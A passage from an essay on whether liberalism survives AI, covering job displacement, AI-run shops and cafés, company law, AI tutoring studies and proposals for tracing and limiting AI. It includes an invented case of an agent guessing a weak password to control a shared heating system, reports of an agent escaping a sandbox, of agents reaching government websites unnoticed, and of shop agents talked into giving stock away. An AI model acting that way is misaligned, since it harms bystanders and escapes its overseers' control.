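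The result depends heavily on what she meant by "fast". If she had expected half of office work to be gone by 2026, today's calm job market should surprise her, and 20 percent may be too high a probability to give it. But if she shared Amodei's view that the losses would come by 2030, she might have given today's calm market a 70 percent chance even under fast displacement. Her belief in fast displacement would then fall only from 70 to 67 percent.

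She also left out the possibility, which Imas and colleagues raise, that little happens for years and then a great deal happens quickly. Suppose she splits her original 70 percent between displacement that is fast from the start and displacement that is delayed and then sudden. A calm job market today is just as likely under delayed displacement as under slow displacement.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of today's calm | Belief after |
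|---|---|---|---|
| Fast from the start | 40% | 20% | 14% |
| Delayed, then sudden | 30% | 80% | 43% |
| Slow throughout | 30% | 80% | 43% |

The evidence still counts strongly against displacement that is fast from the start. But she began by thinking slow and delayed displacement equally likely, and they remain so. More calm months wouldn't change that, as long as both predicted those months equally well. The probability she gives to rapid displacement at some point falls only from 70 to 57 percent. Ball can reasonably say that people who expected mass joblessness by now were wrong, but he can't use the low joblessness so far to show that it will stay low.

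Only evidence on which the two hypotheses' predictions differ could separate them. Measures of how well agents coordinate would help, and wage data might too. Imas expects AI's impact to show up in wages before employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found the opposite among exposed young workers, whose employment has fallen behind while their base pay has adjusted little. The pay data leave out bonuses and shares, so they could miss some of the change. The early trouble for young workers may also have little to do with the transformation Imas has in mind. In that case, a fall in experienced workers' pay would be a more worrying sign than another bad year for graduates.

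## What if companies run by AI outcompete companies run by people?

New companies with no human managers could spread much faster than one would expect from the calm job market. Ball conceded at Harvard that many tenets of liberalism might have to be abandoned if such companies began to outcompete those run by people. By early December 2026 there was little sign of this. In published experiments, AI systems had managed shops, a café and a batch of online businesses, most of which lost money. But the argument that AI-run companies could eventually win is serious, and a modest advantage would be enough if it lasted.

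### The parts of liberalism at risk

Liberals have usually trusted free contracts to protect workers, because an employee who dislikes one employer's terms can go to work for another. If the most successful companies need hardly any staff, workers could keep the legal right to change employers, but it would protect almost nobody because no other employer would offer better terms.

Dispersed ownership is also at risk. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered across the economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think powerful AI changes where control works best, because it can record local knowledge that people could not previously hand over and can process far more information. For example, a baker may know which customers will want rye bread on a wet Tuesday. While only she knows this,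 it makes sense for her to own the bakery. Once an AI system has recorded it, a chain could run her shop and five thousand others from one office. Having many owners would still protect people from depending on one company, but it might be less efficient, and liberals are used to dispersed ownership providing both protection and efficiency.

Consent of the governed could suffer too, if a few AI-run companies supplied most of a country's goods and tax revenue. The council of a town with one big factory can legally raise the factory's taxes, but it rarely dares to. A national parliament could end up in the same position with even less leverage, because AI-run companies might not need the country's workers as the factory needs the town's.

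Finally, liberal law ties responsibility to persons. In his August launch post, Ball wrote that individual autonomy depends on individual responsibility for misusing technology. When AI systems take high-stakes actions that affect bystanders, he wanted people to be able to trace those actions to "a responsible human or human-controlled organization". A fine on an AI-run company would cost its shareholders money, but a court could not imprison the AI manager that made the decision.

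Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, consider liberalism much more resilient than this. They define liberalism as market economies under democratic government, and defend it as the best approach even to a far future with transformative AI and space colonies. They argue that writers who warn of gradual disempowerment underestimate the institutional dynamics that steered liberal societies past earlier predictions of crisis. History partly supports them, though companies needed workers in all of those crises. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* makes Ball its main example of the dilemmas that AI creates for believers in free markets. His concession shows why, since he would normally trust competition to keep power dispersed, but here competition might push people out.

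### How competition could remove human managers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Suppose an online retailer's AI system proposes 200 price changes a day, and its manager has time to check 40. The owner can hire four more managers, lose sales while the other 160 changes wait, or tell the manager to approve everything without reading it. In the last case, the AI system sets the prices and the manager's approval is a formality. A rival that drops the checks avoids both the extra salaries and the lost sales, so it can charge less and has more profit to invest in growing.

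The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a larger advantage. An AI chief executive might learn from everything its copies saw throughout the firm, much as Tesla's driving software can learn from millions of drivers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by contrast, sees only filtered reports and summaries of what his company does. But a company run by AI might also make the same mistake everywhere at once, because it would have no independent-minded regional managers to object.

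Human approval also catches errors, so a company can lose money by dropping it. Suppose that checking a decision costs $20 in wages and delay, the AI system gets one decision in a hundred badly wrong, and the person checking notices half of these mistakes. If each mistake costs $1,000, a check saves $5 on average (0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000), so the company gains by dropping it. If each mistake costs $100,000, a check saves $500 and is worth keeping. But if the AI system improved to one such mistake in 10,000 decisions, the saving would fall to $5 again. Competition should therefore remove people first from frequent decisions where mistakes cost little, then from more serious ones as the systems become more reliable.

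Anthropic's *Project Deal* tried this with low-stakes decisions. Claude agents bought and sold real goods for their owners on the company's Slack without asking them for approval, even during a bidding war. A bad deal on second-hand goods does little harm, but a company that let agents buy other companies without approval would be taking a much greater risk.

All this assumes that AI management gives some firms an edge over others. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) considers an economy with a "datacenter full of geniuses" in every domain, and leaves open how firms would compete in it. If every firm can rent equally good AI, having it gives no firm an advantage. A company might then succeed because of a trusted brand or a good location, even if people made a few of its decisions slowly.

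### Shops, a café and fifteen online businesses

The experiments began in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The store lost money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Claude had an identity crisis and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

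A second phase went much better. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper newer models and customer-management software, and opened more shops in New York and London. Over time, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. This is the best result so far for AI management, but the shops served Anthropic's own offices, where curious customers were plentiful. People could also still manipulate the system. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI-run vending machine, also set up with Andon Labs, to give away all its stock.

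Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) recounts how the project grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. At one of them, a San Francisco boutique called Andon Market, an agent named Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). In August, Luna became the first AI store manager to get a worker dismissed, for being late to 17 of 23 shifts. Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026) reported that Luna recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. A month later, a visitor from the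 news site SFGate found the shop empty of customers and losing money fast.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a $21,000 budget. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, and obtained permits for outdoor seating. By 12 May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of the budget. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When old orders dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take them into account.

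High setup costs could explain some of those early losses, but not the café's later results. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. On many days, the fees for running the model equaled or exceeded the café's revenue. In a café this quiet, replacing the manager with software may not save money.

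The newest test used much stronger models. On 30 November, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five real online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, payment processing, web hosting and email, and could create more agents. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all 15 had lost money by the end. Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising.

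Most human founders would also have little to show after 77 hours. Andon Labs had banned cold outreach, a common way to find a first customer. It had also banned any product that people could get by asking a chatbot, which excluded much of what an AI system can make most easily. Ranking the models by their average profit also rewarded Astra for doing very little. None of these experiments included human managers with the same budget and premises for comparison, so they cannot show how much worse the AI managers did than people would have.

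They do show the same weakness in several settings. The agents can deal with permits, suppliers and websites, but have trouble finding something strangers want to buy. Better memory should prevent another order of 3,000 gloves, but it is less clear what would bring more customers into the café.

### How AI might enter existing companies

Established companies already have customers, so AI management may be more likely to develop inside them. Asirvatham and Mokski, two OpenAI employees, discuss this on Ball's blog. In *The future of the firm*, they recall that they were 24 when they began managing their own teams at OpenAI, and that the team members were AI agents. They describe three ways in which AI might enter a company:

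- **The Promoting.** AI enters beneath people and does the work of junior staff. A new graduate becomes a manager of agents.
- **The Interleaving.** AI works beside people as a colleague.
- **The Layering.** AI forms new middle layers between people at different levels of the company.

A Korean summary of the essay, *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), identifies the essay's central claim as being that an AI system with a broad job is harder to build than a narrow tool, but easier for a company to adopt. Ordinary employees are usually the first to adopt a narrow tool, one by one, whereas an executive can directly bring in a system that does a whole department's work. If this is right, companies could spend years experimenting with assistants and then hand entire departments over to AI quite quickly once suitable systems exist.

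None of the three routes puts AI at the top of the company, but the Layering could leave a company effectively run by AI without anyone deciding that it should be. Suppose AI systems prepare every report the directors read and turn all the directors' decisions into instructions for the staff. The directors would still be in charge on paper, but they would know only what the AI systems reported, and might have no independent way to check whether anyone had followed their orders.

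Asirvatham and Mokski are fairly optimistic. They expect workers to gain more agency and small firms to multiply, but they also expect giant AI holding companies that own other firms. They base these forecasts on existing economic literature and offer no new data. More small firms would help keep ownership dispersed, unless the holding companies bought them. The market could then look competitive even though very few people held economic power.

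### What company law requires of people

The law already keeps AI systems out of a company's highest positions. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a board of directors must manage the business or oversee those who do, and every director must be a human being. British companies need at least one human director. In Germany, only humans can sit on the management board of a stock corporation.

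Directors owe the company care and loyalty. They can delegate most of the work, but English courts require them to keep supervising it. After the trader Nick Leeson's unsupervised dealing destroyed Barings bank in 1995, a judge barred several of its former executives from serving as directors, and held that directors must understand the business well enough to oversee the people they delegate to. Directors who let an AI system run a company they did not understand could face the same criticism. Delaware law is more lenient. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks, but shareholders seldom win cases against boards that did this badly. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and outside experts, though it is unclear whether this covers advice from an AI system.

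Shareholders have far fewer duties. They elect the directors and vote on major changes such as mergers, but they don't have to keep track of what the company does, and they normally risk only the money they invested. A company can also be a shareholder, so there may be several layers of ownership between an AI-run business and any human.

Everyday transactions need even less human involvement. A US federal law from 2000 allows a contract to be valid even if software agreed to it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person or company it binds. An AI manager can therefore buy stock and sell goods without a human signature, and the company is responsible for the AI's actions.

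In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern suggested that a business might operate without people. Someone would set up a limited liability company, a type of firm whose members write most of its rules, and bind it to follow a program's decisions. The founder would then leave the company with no members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this, and many American states dissolve a company that stays without members.

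The more realistic danger is a human director who approves whatever the AI systems propose. Current law does more to ensure that someone is answerable for a company than that anyone understands it. One person could sit on the boards of 300 AI-run companies, and each company's creditors would have someone to sue, but that person might know very little about the business.

### How a small advantage adds up

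If AI-run companies did become profitable, how quickly they spread would depend on how much faster they grew than companies run by people. Suppose AI-run companies start with 1 percent of a market, so human-run companies sell 99 times as much. If AI-run sales grow by 10 percent a year and human-run sales by 3 percent, the ratio of AI-run to human-run sales rises each year by a factor of 1.10/1.03, or about 1.068. AI-run companies then reach half of the market after ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.03) ≈ 70 years. If their sales grow by 40 percent a year instead, the factor is about 1.36 and they reach half of the market in about 15 years.

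| Yearly growth of AI-run companies | Years to 10% of the market | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 70 | 103 |
| 20% | 16 | 30 | 44 |
| 40% | 8 | 15 | 22 |

Even in the fastest case, with 40 percent annual growth, AI-run companies would have less than 5 percent of the market after five years and half of it ten years after that. At the five-year mark, a government could easily conclude that nothing much was happening.

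Growth of 40 percent a year for 15 years multiplies sales by about 156. Very few companies have come close to that, though Amazon's sales grew roughly 120-fold between 1998 and 2013. AI-run companies could grow this much as a group more easily than a single company could, because new firms would keep joining the group and existing ones could switch to AI management. Switching would also make the group's market share rise faster than the table shows.

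In the calculation, each group grows at its own rate regardless of how much customers want to buy. In the 40 percent case, the total market triples in 15 years. If the market grew by only 3 percent a year, AI-run companies could sustain their growth only by taking sales from human-run companies, which would shrink. AI-run companies would then have half of the market in about 13 years.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic about human-run companies. These companies can use AI for most of their work and require human approval only for the few decisions where mistakes are very expensive, which might close most of the growth gap. Laws and customers' preference for people could protect these companies as they protect workers, though foreign competitors may not face the same rules. An AI-run company's growth might also slow once it has won the customers who are easiest to please.

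The model also treats every AI-run company as a loss for people, whoever owns it. Suppose a pension fund with two million members owns a shipping company with an AI manager. The fund's trustees set the company's aims, read independent audits and can replace the manager, and the profits pay for the members' retirement. The company's former staff have lost their bargaining power as workers, but the fund's members still share in its ownership, and people are still responsible for what it does. If the same company belonged to one billionaire who never asked what the AI manager was doing, its market share would be the same, but far more of what Ball wants to protect would be lost.

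## Can people use AI to enlarge their own abilities?

The pension fund's members would keep some power because they own the shipping company. Ball's own, more personal hope is for a "man expanded" who would use AI to understand more without deferring to it, according to The Harvard Crimson's report of his lecture.

Suppose a retired nurse worries about her town's drinking water. She could ask an AI system whether the water is safe and accept the answer. She could also have the system teach her to read the laboratory reports, then dispute its explanations where they seem wrong and take better questions to the next council meeting. The second approach would make her an example of Ball's expanded person. No product can guarantee that result, because the same software allows both uses.

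Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, wants something similar, a future that "allows us to perfect ourselves". He mentions a friend who had Claude optimise a tool-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, in which a player uses software to plan every button press for the fastest possible game. The friend had never run the game, but he had a world record after a couple of days of prompting. He can now do something he could not do before, but he may not understand how the run works and may have contributed little beyond the request.

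To meet Ball's ideal, people must also learn from AI, keep enough skill to judge its work, and add something the AI would not have produced alone.

### Learning from an AI tutor

The best evidence on learning comes from education, where researchers can assign AI tutors at random. Results from two large randomized trials came out in 2026, and pupils gained much more in one than in the other.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) found the larger gain, in a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced each topic, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion. These classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough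 to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

For *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low ran a longer trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In those grades, pupils who were behind in mathematics used both in their daily remedial sessions for up to two school years. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching. The programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Khan Academy without the AI tutor seems to help about as much, so the exercises may account for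 the whole gain.

Nearly every pupil in Tennessee tried Khanmigo, the AI tutor, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days. Even in exercise sessions that included a wrong answer, the typical pupil used it just 17 percent of the time. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers to emphasise the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. That is a reasonable measure of the programme, but it doesn't show that the AI tutor contributed to the gain.

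Differences between the schools and the tests could explain part of the gap between the two results, but how pupils used the tutors probably matters too. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around Gemini, and pupils seldom asked it for direct answers. In Tennessee, asking for help was optional and most pupils usually didn't, and Oreopoulos and Low conclude that giving pupils access to a tutor is not enough. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but most students don't use it that way.

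Ball was speaking to people who would probably use AI to enlarge their own abilities. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson in a well-designed class and another from an AI tutor built for the course. The students learned roughly twice as much from the AI tutor, judging by a test straight afterwards.

Ball's ideal may therefore be realistic for his audience but much less so for others. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. The figures in *Teaching with Gemini* imply that a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil equally far below it gained about 0.06. Such tutoring makes most people more capable but also widens the gaps between them, which is awkward for Ball because he wants power to stay widely spread.

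### Working with AI, then without it

People can also perform better with AI while learning less. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. The students did 48 percent better than their classmates on the practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI. A version of GPT-4 that gave hints like a tutor largely avoided this harm.

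Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among working programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster at the tasks. However, developers who asked it for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

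Those developers were learning something new, but experts might also lose skills they already have. That would be worse for Ball's ideal, because experts are the people best able to catch an AI system's mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients during the three months before the clinics introduced the technology, and in 22.4 percent during the three months after.

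Budzyń and colleagues did not assign the doctors at random, so a change in the patients or in the clinics' workload could explain some of the fall. It is also unclear whether the doctors had forgotten how to recognise adenomas or had become less attentive when working without the software. Lapsed attention would be easier to restore than lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

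Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots still flew well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or working out which navigation step came next. They had kept their physical skills better than their mental skills, which matter most for supervising a machine. Ball's ideal probably requires regular practice without AI. An airline can schedule that practice for its pilots, but most people would have to make themselves do it.

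### What a person adds to the machine's work

A person who overrules a chess program today will usually make the move worse, though chess once seemed to show that people would always have something to add. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers of their own. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to consult and when to trust it. Chess programs have kept improving since then.

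In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found mixed results in other kinds of work. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The combination also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

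In newer medical studies, people also add little to what AI achieves alone. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only their usual reference sources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Members of the public did far worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations. Given the descriptions directly, the AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Some participants left out important details when describing the situation to the model, and others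 did not act on its correct suggestions.

These studies tested models that are now several generations old. Newer models may be easier to consult, but they also leave people fewer mistakes to correct. Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a person who checks its work corrects half of the ten mistakes but wrongly overrules 2 percent of the right answers. Together they get about 93 right (90 + 5 − 1.8), so the person helps. If the AI system improves to 99 right answers and the person checks as before, they get about 97.5 (99 + 0.5 − 2), which is worse than the AI system alone. To help, the person would now have to wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 200 of the right answers. That takes more skill than before, and working with AI may be eroding that skill.

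A count of right answers doesn't show how serious each mistake is. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), expert tutors checked every message that an AI tutor drafted for pupils in five British secondary schools. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with almost no changes, and the pupils learned at least as much as those whose tutors worked without AI. No group used the AI tutor unsupervised, so the trial cannot show how much the checking improved learning. Even if checking made no difference to test scores, a school might still want a person to stop the rare message that could harm a child.

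### Why curiosity and variety might keep their value

Ball's colleagues Asirvatham and Mokski have tried to explain why people might matter even after AI surpasses them at discovery. "The eternal complement", which appeared on Ball's blog three weeks before the Harvard lecture, begins with the work needed to turn ideas into reality. Galileo extended human sight with two lenses and a tube, but the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations in 14 countries. Asirvatham and Mokski call the capacity for such work "institutional intelligence" and treat it as a complement to brilliant ideas, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

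"The Silent Consensus" describes an expectation that "taste", or judgement about what is worth doing, will become scarce because AI is already making ideas easier to carry out. But AI may later generate more good ideas than laboratories and factories can test. If reasoning and simulation can answer most scientific questions, a civilisation might learn a great deal from a few well-chosen experiments ("depth"). If nature is too complicated for that, progress will require ever more equipment and organisation ("width").

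The introduction to a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI员工长文* (2026), gives their three reasons why human curiosity and creativity may still have value:

- People have a continuing responsibility to seek knowledge and enlightenment.
- People may have a different comparative advantage from machines, when it comes to having ideas and carrying them out.
- Different individuals and groups bring a creative diversity that machines cannot easily replace.

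The appeal to responsibility is a moral claim, much like Ball's refusal to give up human primacy. A woman who works through a proof that an AI system found last year still learns something. That is a good reason for her to stay curious, but it does not give anyone else a reason to pay her or ask for her opinion.

Comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory, applies even if machines are better at everything. Suppose an hour of AI time can produce 100 research ideas or complete 100 administrative tasks, while an hour of human time can produce one idea or complete ten tasks. If a person does ten hours of administration, that frees an hour of AI time to produce 100 ideas. The person would have produced only ten ideas in that time, so it makes sense for them to do the administration, as long as AI time is limited. But if an hour of AI time costs 50 cents, an hour of the person's work is worth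 only five cents. People would still be useful, but they might not earn enough to live on. They would also be filling in forms while AI produced the research ideas, which is close to the opposite of what Ball wants. Other numbers would reverse the roles, and nobody knows which numbers will prove realistic.

Diversity is a more promising reason, because a million copies of one model may all miss the same possibility. But people contribute less diversity if they let AI do their thinking. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers rated the stories more creative when the writers could get ideas from AI, but those stories were more alike. Zhou complains that he now recognises Claude's voice in videos, conference slides and pitches from serious people, as if many individuals had merged into "a single repeated fingerprint".

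He also found that Claude Fable 5.2 could often identify him as the author of his unpublished essays, which suggests that writers who have worked on their own style keep something distinctive. He admits some artists use language models to make original work that could not have existed before. So people can use AI without losing their individuality, but Zhou thinks this is currently the exception.

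### More capable people, unchanged institutions

Even if Ball's hope came true for everyone, greater personal ability would not give people control over institutions. The retired nurse may come to understand the water reports better than any councillor, but she will be unable to fix the problems she finds if the council lets an AI system set the safety limits and nobody has to answer her.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes a similar gap in national politics. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. Austin argues that a handful of executives and officials are making the important decisions without political accountability. He objects that nobody elected Sam Altman to decide that the world should accept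 "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. Voters can still remove the officials, and a poll does not show how much they care about AI compared with other issues. But most of the people polled already know what they want, and an AI tutor would not give them a part in the decisions.

Greater ability helps most where people already have some leverage. A court has to hear a tenant's case, so a tenant who uses AI to understand her lease may win a case she would otherwise have dropped. But her landlord can use AI too, and may be able to afford better systems and a lawyer to direct them. If both become more capable, she could understand far more than before and still be no more likely to win.

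Ball's lecture ended with an appeal to individuals, but in August he set his team a question about restructuring a free society, which suggests he knows that self-improvement will not be enough. Restructuring society and improving oneself depend on each other. A law might give citizens the right to overrule an AI system's decision, but they could not use that right well if they had lost the ability to tell when the system was wrong.

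## What rules and institutions could keep people in control?

At Harvard, Ball offered a direction more than a programme. He asked for a positive vision of society's future institutions, but the remarks that The Harvard Crimson reported include no law, regulator or limit on AI. He had come closer to a programme in the blog's launch post in August, where Ball listed six principles for his team's research:

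1. People should keep their autonomy and opportunity in using AI, even at some cost to security and economic growth.
2. This autonomy depends on individuals taking responsibility when they misuse technology.
3. A few serious risks require collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.
4. Where possible, law should level the playing field and favour individuals and small organisations over central power.
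5. Human political, social and economic institutions should keep primacy in directing world affairs, even if they have to take forms that seem alien today.
6. Society will need new ways to achieve "bounded legibility". When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects a bystander's body or property, others must be able to trace it to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. In many other settings, people should be free to use AI anonymously.

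Ball calls the list incomplete and admits that the principles are in some tension. For example, a hobbyist who wants an AI system's help with virology can appeal to his autonomy, while his neighbours can appeal to the need for collective action. Ball promises that his team will try to explain, as concretely as it can, how to balance such claims.

### Power against power

Ball's general answer to domination is a balance of power. He takes the idea from the American Founders, who borrowed their metaphors from Newton's physics. They assumed that people and organisations seek power as predictably as planets attract one another, and they tried to set those tendencies against each other. Ball accepts that some actors will be far more powerful than others, just as the bodies in a solar system differ greatly in size, and he doubts that the most radical decentralisation is the answer.

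According to Ball, power is badly balanced if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, or if individuals lack broad access to AI and control over how they use it. He would presumably accept some restrictions on dangerous uses, but not a system in which a few companies or officials decide what everyone else may do.

Political checks work only while each side can withhold something the other needs. A legislature can restrain a president by refusing money, because the president has to pay soldiers. Ball warned that automation could end this kind of dependence. People would then need other sources of leverage, which Ball did not name in August. These could include several competing AI suppliers, or courts with their own technical experts and the power to have a system switched off.

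### Tracing an agent that did damage

An invented case shows what bounded legibility would require. A tenant in a business park asks an AI agent to cut her heating bill. The agent finds that all the units share one control system, guesses its weak password and turns down the heating for the whole park overnight. By morning, a stranger in the next building has lost orchids worth $40,000. He never agreed to deal with the agent and does not know it exists.

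To find out what happened and who should answer for it, he needs four kinds of record:

- **A code attached to the action.** The heating controller stores the time, the command and a code that the agent had to present, much as a car has to carry a number plate.
- **A link from the code to a customer.** The company that provides the agent knows who was using it.
- **A log of the agent's steps.** It shows which systems the agent entered, how it got the password and whether anyone approved the command.
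- **The tenant's instructions.** They show whether she told the agent to break in or only asked for a lower bill.

Different people should see different parts of these records. The owner of the business park can read the controller's log and pass the code to the orchid grower, since the code alone doesn't reveal a name. The grower can then ask the provider to preserve its records and ask a court to order the provider to identify its customer. American courts already do something similar for anonymous speech online. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company suing an anonymous critic must try to notify the critic and produce enough evidence before a judge will allow the critic to be identified. A similar rule would prevent a neighbour who was merely curious and had suffered no loss from learning the tenant's identity.

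Her instructions are the most private record, because she may have told the agent that she is ill and behind on her rent. The grower's lawyer will want to read everything, but a court could appoint an independent expert to read the conversation and disclose only the parts about the heating.

Privacy and tracing conflict most sharply over what to record, because the provider must decide before anyone knows there will be damage. If it records only actions that look dangerous, it will miss a thermostat adjustment. Recording everything would create a detailed record of customers' lives that hackers, the police or a prying employee might read. Deleting the records after 90 days unless somebody has made a claim would reduce that danger, but some victims discover damage later than that.

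Another approach would let people use AI anonymously to read, write and ask questions, but require an agent to have a registered sponsor before it could spend money or send commands to other people's equipment. This would protect most of the free expression that Ball wants anonymity for. It would work badly when an agent exceeds its permissions, as the tenant's agent did, because the agent could log in with a stolen password and look like a human user. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year, and the company failed to notice at the time. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, no provider keeps records. Manufacturers could make heating controllers that reject commands from unidentified agents, which might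 have saved the orchids, but this would not stop an agent with a stolen password.

Even with perfect tracing, a court would still have to divide the blame to decide who pays. The tenant never asked for a break-in, the provider sold an agent that committed one, and the park's owner chose a weak password. If the court put most of the blame on the tenant and she had no savings, the grower would get little unless the law required people who use such agents to carry insurance, as it does for drivers.

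### How OpenAI's leaders would limit superintelligence

Ball's principles set no ceiling on AI's abilities, but OpenAI's statement of 30 November calls for one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman propose that the labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to do so, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

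They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. In the standard version, a model reads a text and assigns a probability to each word (or piece of a word) before seeing it. If it gives the actual words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For example, if it gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

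Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, provided that the labs use the same text and none of them has trained on it. But it is a strange measure of how far AI exceeds people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small, early models beat people at this task, though they were much worse than people at most others. A lab can also make a model more capable after its initial training, for example by teaching it to use tools or having it work in a team of agents, with little or no improvement in perplexity. Altman and Brockman also suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is more promising because it is much closer to what Ball wants to protect.

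In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind.

### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei published a plan for legislation on the same day. Stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", writes Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he thinks the industry must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. His plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five parts:

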